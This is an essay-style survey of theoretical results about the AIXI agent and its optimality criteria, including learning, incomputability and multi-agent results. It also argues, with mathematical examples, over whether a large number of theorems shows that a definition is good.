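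The thesis reviews eight notions of optimality and finds that only asymptotic optimality is both nontrivial and objective for general environments, though agents that meet it still have some undesirable properties. Both findings are right. Some policies meet the criterion and others don't, regardless of the choice of prior, so the definition isn't degenerate in the way that Pareto optimality or maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence is. But it fails to pick out the good policies, because an agent can meet it by ruining itself to settle a remote possibility and fail it by leaving the question open for good reason.

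## What the theorems about AIXI establish

None of the optimality criteria that AIXI satisfies reliably picks out good agents. But much of the theory concerns other questions, such as what AIXI learns and how far it is from being computable. The table sorts some representative theorems by the priors they cover and by what they establish.

| Theorem | Universal priors covered | What it amounts to |
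|---|---|---|
| AIXI's estimate of its own future reward converges to the true value | All | A substantive guarantee |
| No AIXI is computable | All | A substantive limit |
| A program can home in on a policy nearly as good as AIXI in the mixture | All lower semicomputable ones | A substantive guarantee |
| AIXI is Pareto optimal | All | A degenerate property, since every policy has it |
| AIXI has the highest Legg-Hutter intelligence | AIXI's own | A degenerate property, since the choice of prior decides the winner |
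| AIXI follows an arbitrary policy for fear of punishment | Specially built ones | A defect |
| AIXI stops exploring too early in some environments | All | A defect |

### Learning the value of one's own policy

Suppose an agent follows policy π in the true environment μ, and let *h*<sub>t</sub> be the history up to step *t*. Then, with probability 1,

$$V_\xi^\pi(h_t)-V_\mu^\pi(h_t)\to 0\quad\text{as } t\to\infty.$$

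The reward that the mixture ξ predicts for the policy π approaches the reward that π will earn. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* proves this result. Hutter's 2005 book had a weaker version, in which the difference shrinks on average.

First, ξ contains μ with some weight *w*, so ξ and π together give any event at least *w* times the probability that μ and π give it. Second, Blackwell and Dubins published a theorem in 1962 showing that if two distributions are related in this way and the true one generates the data, their predictions about the whole remaining future become almost identical. Third, a value is the expectation of a number between 0 and 1, so two values cannot differ by more than the largest disagreement about the probability of any event.

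For example, suppose an agent always pulls the same slot machine, which pays 1 on 80 percent of pulls. The agent considers only two hypotheses, that the machine pays on 50 percent of pulls or on 80 percent, and starts out 99 percent sure of the first, so it expects 0.503 per pull. After 50 pulls and 40 wins, the evidence favours the second hypothesis by a factor of about 15,000, and the agent expects 0.798 per pull.

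The theorem holds for every universal prior, even a dogmatic one, but the prior affects how fast the agent learns. *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2009) shows that, for any fixed sequence of actions, the expected squared errors in the predicted probabilities add up to at most *K*(μ) ln 2, which is about 693 when *K*(μ) is 1,000 bits. *K* depends on the reference machine, so the bound does too.

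They also write that AIXI "will rapidly learn an accurate model of the environment and proceed to act optimally". Neither theorem supports the claim that AIXI will act optimally, because both concern only the actions the agent actually takes.

### How incomputable AIXI is

Some incomputable functions are harder to approximate than others. A function is limit-computable if a program can produce an endless series of guesses that approaches the right answer, even if nobody can tell from the guesses how close they are. For example, a program can guess whether another program ever halts by answering "no" while it runs and switching to "yes" if it stops. Functions one level up can be approximated this way only with a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly reports whether any given program halts.

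Leike's thesis shows that the value of each action in a universal mixture is limit-computable if the prior is lower semicomputable. Picking the best action is harder, because if two actions have exactly the same value, their estimates may change order forever and the program may never settle on one. AIXI is therefore at most one level higher in the arithmetical hierarchy.

The difficulty disappears if the agent may fall short of the best value by a small ε. A program can then keep its current choice until another action looks better by a fixed margin, and it will switch only finitely often. So for every lower semicomputable prior, some limit-computable policy achieves a value within ε of AIXI's in the mixture.

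No AIXI is computable, whatever the reference machine. The proof uses the convergence theorem and starts by supposing that some AIXI is computable. Then some computable environment gives reward 0 as long as the agent acts like this AIXI and reward 1 forever after its first departure. In this environment, AIXI would learn that its own policy earns nothing. As in Orseau's proof that AIXI stops exploring, the true environment would keep enough weight to make departing from that policy look better. AIXI would eventually depart from its own policy, which is a contradiction.

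A stronger result does depend on the machine. The thesis constructs a prior under which even a policy within 1/9 of the best value must solve the halting problem. Like the dogmatic prior, this prior gives much of its weight to an environment that copies ξ, but here the copying stops when the agent observes a string that encodes a program. One action then gives reward 1/2 forever, and the other gives reward 1 forever if the program halts but ends the environment if it doesn't. The agent's choice therefore reveals whether the program halts. For other machines, the thesis proves only that AIXI is incomputable and at most one level above limit-computable, so its exact level remains open.

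The same work exposed a flaw in Hutter's 2005 definition of value, which counted only the rewards in histories that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and no further reward, but the environment never ends. An agent using Hutter's definition chooses the 0.01. The upper bounds on that agent's incomputability are also a level higher. The recursive definition of value that Leike and Hutter use avoids both problems.

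### Hypotheses that stop predicting

When an environment's probabilities for the next percept add up to less than 1, the shortfall is usually interpreted as the agent's chance of death. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, argue that ignorance is an equally natural interpretation. A hypothesis with a shortfall then represents every probability distribution that spreads the missing probability over possible futures. The agent judges each policy by the worst of these distributions.

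The two readings can lead to different choices. In one of their examples, action 1 always brings reward 1, while action 2 brings reward 2 but each time has a 1/2 chance of ending the interaction before the reward arrives. No other rewards are possible, and the discounts are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on.

| Policy | Shortfall means death | Shortfall means ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Always action 1 | 1 | 1 |
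| Always action 2 | 2/3 | 4/3 |

Under ignorance, the worst that can happen in the missing futures is a reward of 1 at every step, so action 2 is better. If 0 is a possible reward and no reward is negative, the worst future is 0 forever, which is worth the same as death. Wyeth and Hutter prove that in this case the pessimistic calculation gives exactly the standard value, whatever the reference machine.

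Wyeth and Hutter also let the agent maximize any continuous utility function over histories, not just reward, and prove that a best policy still exists. Continuity roughly means that the distant future cannot make a large difference to utility. Without it, there may be no best policy. For example, suppose the only reward is for the first press of a button, and pressing it at step *t* earns 1 − 1/*t*. With no discounting, waiting one more step is always better. Wyeth and Hutter describe their analysis as exploratory and concede that ignorance does not by itself justify pessimism.

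### Agents that predict one another

AIXI is not computable, so a world that contains another AIXI will generally not be among its hypotheses, and in that case the convergence theorem gives no guarantee.

Game theorists know this as the grain of truth problem. In 1993 Kalai and Lehrer proved that Bayesian players in an infinitely repeated game approach a Nash equilibrium, in which nobody can gain by changing strategy alone, if each player gives positive weight to the strategies the others actually use. Guaranteeing this condition requires a class of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that class.

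*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) recounts a small example of such a class. Two players repeat a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both earn 3/4 if they both cooperate and 1/4 if they both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns 1 and the other player earns 0. Each strategy in the class cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and defects forever after. If a player expects the other to use one of these strategies, a best response is also in the class. Leike points out in his thesis that adding just tit for tat, which repeats the other player's last move, breaks this property.

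The general solution uses reflective oracles, which answer questions of the form "Will this program print A with probability above *p*?", even when the program can consult the same oracle. They avoid contradiction because they may answer at random when the probability is exactly *p*. For example, a program could ask whether it will print A with probability above 1/2, then print B if the answer is yes and A if it is no. A fixed answer would be wrong, so the oracle says yes half the time. The program then prints A with probability exactly 1/2, which is the case where a random answer is allowed.

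Using such an oracle, Wyeth and colleagues define a class of strategies that contains every computable strategy and the best responses for every reasonable prior over the class. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with beliefs over this class approach an equilibrium. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein presented a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's problem in 2016, but Wyeth and colleagues write that they did not fully state or prove it.

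If the players don't know the game, the theorem applies to players who use Thompson sampling instead of Bayes-optimal play, because its proof requires enough exploration. For any computable game and any ε > 0, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best response tends to 1. These strategies are limit-computable because some reflective oracle is limit-computable. The result doesn't depend on a particular prior, but all the players must share one oracle.

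### Agents inside their own world

AIXI treats its actions as inputs from outside the world, like a player's inputs to a video game. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines the most direct alternative, "joint AIXI", which uses a single Solomonoff distribution for the whole history and so predicts its own actions as well as its percepts. Researchers had usually assumed, without proof, that this would not work.

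Wyeth and Hutter consider an environment where each percept just copies the agent's last action. They prove that for some infinite sequence of actions, the probability that joint AIXI's distribution gives to the percepts so far, given the actions, falls towards 0. The ordinary mixture includes the copying environment with some positive weight *w*, so it always gives those percepts a probability of at least *w*.

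An adversary has to choose the harmful actions, and nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever take them. Rescaling the probabilities at each step so that they add to 1 solves the problem for deterministic environments, but the stochastic case is open. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that these difficulties justify Hutter's building a separate mixture that takes actions as given. They also favour a version of AIXI with a reflective oracle. This version can treat its own actions as part of the world it predicts, but it still assumes unlimited computing power.

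In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans and colleagues study agents whose hypotheses describe whole universes, including the agents themselves. Such an agent can treat its own choice as evidence about what similar agents will do. In the prisoner's dilemma above, if the other player makes the same choice with probability *q*, the expected reward is 3*q*/4 for cooperating and 1 − 3*q*/4 for defecting, so the agent cooperates if *q* is above 2/3. An agent that considers only the effects of its action defects even against an exact copy of itself, because defecting earns 1/4 more whatever the copy does.

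Meulemans and colleagues prove that if their agents have a grain of truth, they approach an equilibrium in which each agent's policy is nearly optimal according to its own beliefs, though those beliefs may be wrong about actions the agent never takes. With a reflective oracle, the agents can have a grain of truth while considering every computable universe. They also prove that for agents with a Solomonoff prior, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment, because a universe of similar agents has a shorter description than one of dissimilar agents. The amount of information depends on program lengths, and therefore on the reference machine.

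### The agent and the criteria

The convergence theorem is mainly a result about the mixture. It holds for any policy, including one that acts at random, and for any countable class of environments with positive weights. The definition of AIXI adds an agent that acts on the mixture's estimates. Both the proof that no AIXI is computable and Orseau's proof depend on the agent acting this way.

None of the substantive results above assumes that AIXI is Pareto optimal or has the highest intelligence score, so they are evidence that AIXI's definition is fruitful, but not that these two optimality criteria are. Asymptotic optimality has been more fruitful, since it led to new agents and the proof about unknown games uses it in one step.

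AIXI has also become a benchmark for other agents. Kim and Lee prove that their agent AIQI eventually comes within ε of AIXI's value in the universal mixture, a standard that depends on the prior.

### An approximation that ran on a computer

Hutter's theory left it unclear whether AIXI could guide the design of a practical algorithm. Veness and colleagues, whose work appeared in its final form in 2011, built the first feasible approximation. It replaces AIXI's two main components:

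- Prediction: instead of all programs, the agent mixes models that predict the next bit from the most recent ones, and it favours simpler models. The method is called context tree weighting.
- Planning: instead of examining every possible future, the agent samples futures with a method called Monte Carlo tree search.

The tests covered nine problems, including small mazes, tic-tac-toe, a three-card poker game and a version of Pacman with limited vision. While learning, the agent simulated 500 futures per decision, looked between 2 and 12 steps ahead, and used at most the last 32 to 96 bits of its history. The computer had eight processor cores and 24 gigabytes of memory.

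Pacman was the largest problem. The agent moved through a 17-by-17 maze with four ghosts but received only 16 bits of information per step about nearby walls, visible ghosts and food. It gained 10 points for each food pellet and lost 50 if a ghost caught it. With four actions and 65,536 possible observations, there are about 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> conceivable four-step futures, even without counting different rewards.

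The agent also took random actions while learning, which are not part of AIXI's definition. In Pacman, nearly all its actions were random at first, and about 37 percent still were after 100,000 steps. Veness and colleagues added the random actions because an agent that plans only a few steps ahead overlooks the later benefits of exploring.

Veness and colleagues showed that the theory could lead to a working program, and they called their results encouraging. But the best-known successes of the following years came from a different approach. According to Leike's thesis, a program called DQN learned Atari games from screen pixels and reached 75 percent of a human tester's performance on 29 of 49 games. DQN estimates the value of actions directly with a neural network, without a Bayesian mixture or a model of the environment.

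### The case for AIXI today

AIXI's proponents now present it mainly as a theoretical model of very capable agents. Genewein and colleagues call the incomputability of AIXI and of the intelligence measure "the big crux". Based on existing approximations, they argue that the measure is still a continuous scale, and that agents with the right algorithms can in principle score higher on it given more computing power and data.

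People disagree about whether existing theory describes ideal agents well. The blog post *We are confused about agency* argues that fields from economics to learning theory already supply most of the necessary concepts. In the discussion below the post, the author adds that maximising expected utility works well as a model of ideal agents, and doubts that an elegant theory of agents with limited computing power exists. One critic thinks that the flaws in the current theory point to a much better one, as flaws in older physics led to relativity. Another expects a correct theory of limited agents to become a theory of unlimited ones as the limits are relaxed. The author replies that this would be true of such a theory if one existed, but that it doesn't show one exists.

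AIXI Labs, a safety research organisation founded in 2026, centres its work on AIXI. It aims to strengthen the technical case that superintelligent AI threatens humanity's survival, and to develop safer variants of AIXI whose methods it can transfer to agents based on language models. Its funders include the Alignment Project of the UK's AI Security Institute. Yegon Kim, who co-wrote the paper on AIQI, is one of its research fellows.

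The founders argue that the central safety problem is how an agent should generalise when some mistakes are irreversible, and that textbook reinforcement learning ignores such permanent traps. AIXI's class of environments includes them. The founders believe that agents trained by reinforcement over long periods will come to resemble some version of AIXI as they grow more powerful, but admit that this claim needs more rigour. They also list open questions, such as how to model agents that reason about themselves and how limits on computation affect the preference for simplicity. One founder provisionally takes a "modest stance" that AIXI is the minimal model rich enough to capture the problems of aligning a superintelligence.

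A critic who commented on the announcement accepts that one can define a series of agents that approaches AIXI, but sees little reason to think real AI systems are developing in that direction. AIXI maximises reward, whereas developers use reward to produce the behaviour they want. They first train models on large amounts of data, then give rewards in short episodes that people can judge fairly easily. The critic therefore thinks advanced AI solves a different problem, closer to working out what another person wants, although Bayesian methods may still help to analyse it. In the same discussion, someone replying on behalf of the project describes language models as the best known approximation to AIXI.

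The theorems do not settle this dispute, because they concern AIXI and its variants, not the systems developers train. But the modest stance does not require AIXI to be optimal. A model used to identify dangers can be useful because of its defects, provided real agents share them.

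## Whether many theorems show that a definition is good

Researchers have been proving theorems about AIXI for more than a quarter of a century, and it is tempting to take this as a sign that Hutter found the right definition. Set out in full, the argument is:

- Good definitions tend to yield many theorems.
- Hutter's definition has yielded many theorems.
- So Hutter's definition is probably good.

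The argument omits a premise it needs, that bad definitions rarely lead to many theorems. If bad definitions lead to many theorems as often as good ones do, the theorems are no evidence that a definition is good. Suppose that one in five proposed definitions is good and 90 percent of the good ones lead to many theorems. If only 10 percent of the bad ones do, a definition with many theorems has a 69 percent chance of being good. If 60 percent of the bad ones do, the chance is only 27 percent, not much more than the initial 20 percent.

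The premise about good definitions is plausible, but mathematicians can take a long time to prove the theorems. David Corfield's *The importance of mathematical conceptualisation* describes the slow acceptance of groupoids. Mathematicians usually describe symmetry with groups, in which any two elements can be combined. In a groupoid, two elements combine only if the first ends where the second starts, as with car journeys between cities. A trip from London to Birmingham can follow one from Bangor to London, but not one from Bangor to Cardiff.

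H. Brandt introduced groupoids in 1926, and seventy years later the geometer Alan Weinstein was still explaining to colleagues that they capture symmetries that groups miss. Corfield argues that acceptance was slow because groupoids reorganised existing fields and opened new ones, but supplied few new techniques for solving old problems. A count of solved problems would have undervalued them for decades. A lack of theorems is therefore weak evidence against a definition, at least while the definition is new. The premise about bad definitions is even less well supported.

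### Theories about almost nothing

Take the functions *f* on the interval from 0 to 1 whose change over a distance *d* is at most some constant *C* times *d*²:

$$|f(x+d)-f(x)|\le C\,d^2 .$$

This looks like a promising kind of smoothness. If *f* and *g* meet the condition with constants *C* and *D*, their sum meets it with constant *C* + *D*. If their absolute values are also at most *M* and *N*, respectively, their product meets it with constant *MD* + *NC*. Every function that meets the condition is also differentiable everywhere, because its average slope over a distance *d* is at most *C* times *d* in size, which shrinks to zero with *d*.

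But every such function is constant. To prove it, take any two points *a* < *b* and cut the interval between them into *n* equal pieces. Over each piece the function changes by at most *C* times the square of the piece's length, so

$$|f(b)-f(a)|\le n\cdot C\left(\frac{b-a}{n}\right)^2=\frac{C(b-a)^2}{n}.$$

This holds for every *n*, so the difference must be zero. For example, with *C* = 1 and the interval from 0 to 1, the difference is at most 0.1 with ten pieces and at most 0.001 with a thousand.

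The theorems about sums, products and slopes are true, but they don't show that only constant functions meet the definition. If we replace *d*² with the distance *d*, the theorems about sums and products still hold, with the same proofs. Dividing the interval into pieces now gives only the bound *C*(*b* − *a*), however many pieces there are. The functions that meet this weaker condition are called Lipschitz functions. They include *x* and sin *x*, and are a standard tool of analysis. The theorems about sums and products therefore hold for both a useful concept and an almost empty one.

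In *Definitions, Definitions, Do We Need Them?* (2010), the computer scientist Richard Lipton tells of a Princeton student who had proved many neat results about such functions. At the thesis defence, a visiting professor asked for an example that was not constant. There was none, which ended the thesis. Lipton hopes the story is an urban legend. A reader who had heard it at Princeton in 1977 remembered a kinder ending, in which the examiners found the theorems interesting and precise enough for a good grade.

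Lipton's example of a silly definition is the "special prime", a number *p* for which *p*, *p* + 2 and *p* + 4 are all prime. The number 3 is special, since 5 and 7 are prime. It is the only special prime, because the three numbers leave different remainders when divided by 3, so one of them is a multiple of 3. The only prime multiple of 3 is 3, and *p* must be the one that equals 3, since *p* + 2 and *p* + 4 are greater than 3.

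Theorems about special primes are easy to find. Every special prime is one less than a multiple of 4, and its square is one more than a multiple of 8. Since 3 is the only special prime, each proof consists of checking 3. If the definition had *p* + 6 in place of *p* + 4, it would cover 5, 11, 17, 41 and more, and claims about all of them would take some work to prove or refute.

A definition can yield many easy theorems because almost nothing meets it, which leaves few cases for a general claim to cover, or because everything meets it, which makes it easy to prove that any particular thing does. Hutter's one-line proof of Pareto optimality works for every mixture with positive weights, so each new variant of AIXI gets its own optimality theorem. *Quantum AIXI* (2025), which extends the theory to quantum information, still lists such results among AIXI's credentials, describing the classical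 agent as "Pareto-optimal and self-optimising", although over the class of all computable environments every agent is Pareto optimal and no agent is self-optimising.

### Which definition the theorems belong to

Treating AIXI as another case of a bad definition with many theorems partly confuses two definitions, that of the agent and that of Pareto optimality. The substantive results come from the definition of the agent. Pareto optimality yielded little beyond Hutter's theorem and its discounted version before Leike and Hutter proved it trivial for AIXI's class of environments.

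Two definitions, though, are both fruitful and degenerate. Theorems about Legg-Hutter intelligence establish which scores are possible and how closely computable policies can approach them, yet the choice of prior can reverse its rankings. The definition of AIXI is also degenerate if the agent has a finite lifetime and any universal prior is allowed, because every policy is then an AIXI for some prior. If the lifetime is unlimited, the definition excludes many policies, including every computable policy and every asymptotically optimal one.

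The number of theorems is also an unreliable measure. Leike and Hutter begin their 2015 paper with a list of known positive results about AIXI, including that it is Pareto optimal, that it is balanced Pareto optimal, and that it has maximal Legg-Hutter intelligence. The last two are the same result, which is true by construction, and every agent is Pareto optimal. None of the three therefore gives an independent reason to prefer AIXI.

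Counting theorems also gives favorable and unfavorable results the same weight. The count includes both the theorem that AIXI learns the value of its own policy and the theorem that it can fail forever to look for a better one.

One could count only significant theorems. Tappenden points out that anyone can invent more general versions of a known theorem, most of them uninteresting. He suggests that mathematicians consider a consequence significant if, among other things, it helps answer a "why" question that people are already asking. By this standard, the proof that every policy is Pareto optimal matters more than the proof that AIXI is, because it explains why AIXI's Pareto optimality never depended on the choice of universal prior.

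### The best case for counting

Mathematicians have had good reason to trust theorems as a sign of good concepts. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, the mathematician David Bessis argues that people find proofs so hard that they could usually make progress only by first developing new concepts. Solving a famous problem was therefore strong evidence of a new idea. Bessis himself became known for proving a classical conjecture about reflection groups, but he considers his better work to be two definitions in a preprint he never submitted to a journal, one of which made the proof possible.

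This argument supports giving weight to hard theorems that settle questions people had asked before the definition existed, rather than to the number of theorems. AIXI's Pareto optimality is neither hard to prove nor an answer to an older question. The theory's best candidate for such a theorem is the solution to the grain of truth problem, which game theorists had posed seven years before Hutter introduced AIXI. Research on AIXI led to that solution, though the solution uses a different agent for unknown games.

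Bessis thinks AI weakens even this narrower inference, because a machine can prove a theorem without developing concepts that people can use elsewhere. A declaration signed by 25 Fields Medalists in September 2026 describes solving problems as "only a tool and proxy" for understanding. Tao (2026), one of the signatories, reproduces it in full in his blog post *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*.

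The following month, OpenAI released 722 machine-written manuscripts with full or partial solutions to 372 open problems. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, object that such a release separates solving from understanding and uses up mathematicians' limited attention. Machine-written proofs also make a count of theorems easy to inflate, though DeMillo and Lipton are not concerned with how to judge definitions. Someone with enough computing power could now produce a large literature on almost any definition, good or bad.

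Another defence of counting theorems starts from Lakatos's view that definitions improve through criticism of proofs. The theorem that showed that Pareto optimality is trivial came from the same research that had produced the criterion, and Hutter, who invented AIXI, co-authored it. The theorem was possible only because Hutter had stated his claim exactly, since nobody can prove or refute that AIXI is the best agent until someone says what "best" means. Leike and Hutter ended their paper by asking what good optimality criteria for general agents would be, and the work on Thompson sampling, Inq and Mentee followed within five years.

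An embarrassing theorem can be valuable because mathematicians learn something from it whether they change the definition or keep it. One of Lipton's examples is the definition of a curve as the path of a point that moves continuously within a square. Giuseppe Peano discovered that such a path can pass through every point of the square. One response is to require smooth motion, which rules out such paths. A reader of Lipton's post suggested instead accepting that curves are deeper than they seemed.

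However, this defence credits the definition for what the inquiry achieved. Investigating a thermometer that always shows 20 degrees may lead to a better thermometer, but that does not make the broken one a good instrument. Hutter's definitions helped the inquiry into AIXI by being exact, which Carnap treated as a separate virtue from fruitfulness.

The history also fits Lakatos's account only loosely. In his examples, the step where a proof fails shows which condition to add to repair the theorem. Nobody has repaired Pareto optimality for the class of all computable environments. Researchers turned instead to asymptotic optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter had studied in 2011, four years before the triviality theorem.

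### Better signs of quality

Lipton recommends two kinds of evidence that a definition is right. One is that very different definitions turn out to be equivalent, as with continuous functions. The other is that the definition has the expected consequences, such as the sum of two continuous functions being continuous. Both tests are useful, but almost empty concepts can pass them too. The functions with the *d*² condition behave well under addition, and "special prime" is equivalent to "equal to 3".

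The case of AIXI suggests four more demanding tests:

- The definition separates the cases it was meant to separate.
- Its verdicts do not depend on arbitrary choices.
- It connects with ideas that people had other reasons to care about.
- It serves the goal for which it was proposed.

The table applies them over the class of all computable environments.

| Test | Pareto optimality | Legg-Hutter intelligence | Asymptotic optimality |
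|---|---|---|---|
| Separates cases | No, every policy passes | Yes, under most fixed priors | Yes, and AIXI fails |
| Survives arbitrary choices | Yes, but only because the answer is always yes | No, the prior can reverse the ranking | Mostly, though the discount matters |
| Connects with independent ideas | Yes, with admissibility in statistics | Partly, with psychologists' definitions and Bayesian decision theory | Yes, with regret and with equilibrium in games |
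| Serves its goal | No | Only if people agree on a prior | Where mistakes are recoverable |

The quickest check is to ask for one thing that meets the definition and one that doesn't, which extends the visiting professor's question. If someone had asked in 2002 for a policy that is not Pareto optimal, the search for an answer might have led to the triviality theorem. The question can also show that suspicion of a definition is unwarranted. Another reader of Lipton's post had introduced "cordial" graphs in 1987 and mentioned more than 100 papers about them. A graph is a set of points, some of them joined by lines. It is cordial if one can label each point 0 or 1 so that the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by at most one, and so do the numbers of lines whose ends have the same label and lines whose ends have different labels.

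A triangle is cordial, since the labels 0, 0 and 1 give one line whose ends have the same label and two whose ends have different labels. Four points that are all joined to one another are not cordial, because two points must have each label, which gives two lines with matching ends and four with different ends. These examples show that the definition includes some graphs and excludes others, which the number of papers about it does not show.

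Excluding some cases doesn't make a definition good, since "special prime" excludes every prime but one. The *d*² condition even separates constant functions perfectly from all others, which makes it useful for proving that a function is constant but a poor subject for a theory of smooth functions. One therefore has to say beforehand which cases the definition should separate.

An obvious test case for a definition of optimality is the agent that minimises its expected reward. This agent is Pareto optimal, but it has the lowest possible Legg-Hutter intelligence. It is also not asymptotically optimal. If one lever always gives reward 1 and another always gives 0, an asymptotically optimal agent must eventually keep receiving nearly 1. A minimiser that did so would come to expect nearly 1, and would then switch to the other lever because it expected less there.

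One test of a definition is whether it depends on arbitrary choices, such as the choice of reference machine. Pareto optimality passes, but so would any other criterion that every agent meets, so the test is informative only for definitions that distinguish between agents. Legg-Hutter intelligence fails because changing the reference machine can change which of two agents is more intelligent. Agreeing on a machine would make the scores definite, as agreeing on a unit does for lengths, but switching from metres to feet never changes which of two objects is longer.

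Asymptotic optimality does not use a prior, and the class of computable environments is the same in every programming language. The criterion does depend on the discount, however. Genewein and colleagues note that when a task has no fixed end, there is no single correct way to weigh near rewards against distant ones. Someone therefore has to choose a discount, which is less arbitrary than choosing a language because the discount expresses what the agent is supposed to care about. Still, the choice can determine whether any deterministic policy meets even the weak version of the criterion. An agent can also meet one version and fail another, as Thompson sampling does.

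Tappenden uses quadratic reciprocity as an example of strong connections. Work on it linked fields that had seemed to have little in common, including the division of the circle, complex analysis and the theory of elliptic functions. Tappenden also cites a list of 221 proofs of the theorem. The number matters here because the proofs use significantly different techniques.

The three equivalent descriptions of the most intelligent agent don't independently support the definition, because they all come from the same average and were bound to agree. Pareto optimality is connected to admissibility in statistics, but a connection to an established concept doesn't guarantee that a definition is useful for a new purpose.

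Asymptotic optimality connects with regret, the difference between the reward an agent earns and what the best policy would have earned. Researchers study regret in much simpler settings too. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* reports a bound by Auer and colleagues from 2009 for ergodic Markov decision processes. Let *S* be the number of states, *A* the number of actions, and *d* the average number of steps that a policy needs to get from any state to any other. Apart from logarithmic factors, the regret after *t* steps is at most of the order of

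$$d\,S\sqrt{A\,t}.$$

If the agent runs 100 times as long, the bound on its total regret grows by a factor of 10, so the bound on its average regret per step falls to a tenth. Asymptotic optimality has no such rate, only the thesis's long-run guarantee for environments where the agent can recover from mistakes.

Hutter proposed Pareto optimality as a necessary condition for a good agent, but every agent meets it, so it cannot rule out any bad ones. Asymptotic optimality was meant to identify agents that learn to act well. Leike and Hutter object that, to achieve it where mistakes are irreversible, BayesExp has to explore in ways that are, by its own estimate, very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous.

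Legg and Hutter wanted a general measure of machine intelligence, and AIXI marks its upper limit. Genewein and colleagues accept that this limit does not tell engineers how to build anything, and suggest that thermodynamics likewise gives no recipe for a modern engine. The comparison is generous to AIXI, because a heat engine's maximum efficiency depends only on the temperatures between which it works, while which agent counts as most intelligent depends on the choice of programming language.

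The test of serving a goal is easy to abuse, because people can change the goal after a definition fails. Even the definition of "special prime" serves the goal of illustrating a silly definition. The fair procedure is to judge a definition first by the goal its author stated. Anyone who proposes a new goal should then compare the definition with others that might serve that goal better. Hutter introduced AIXI as the most intelligent unbiased agent, but some of its current supporters value it as a model of what could go wrong with a superintelligence. They would need to show that AIXI represents those dangers better than other models do.
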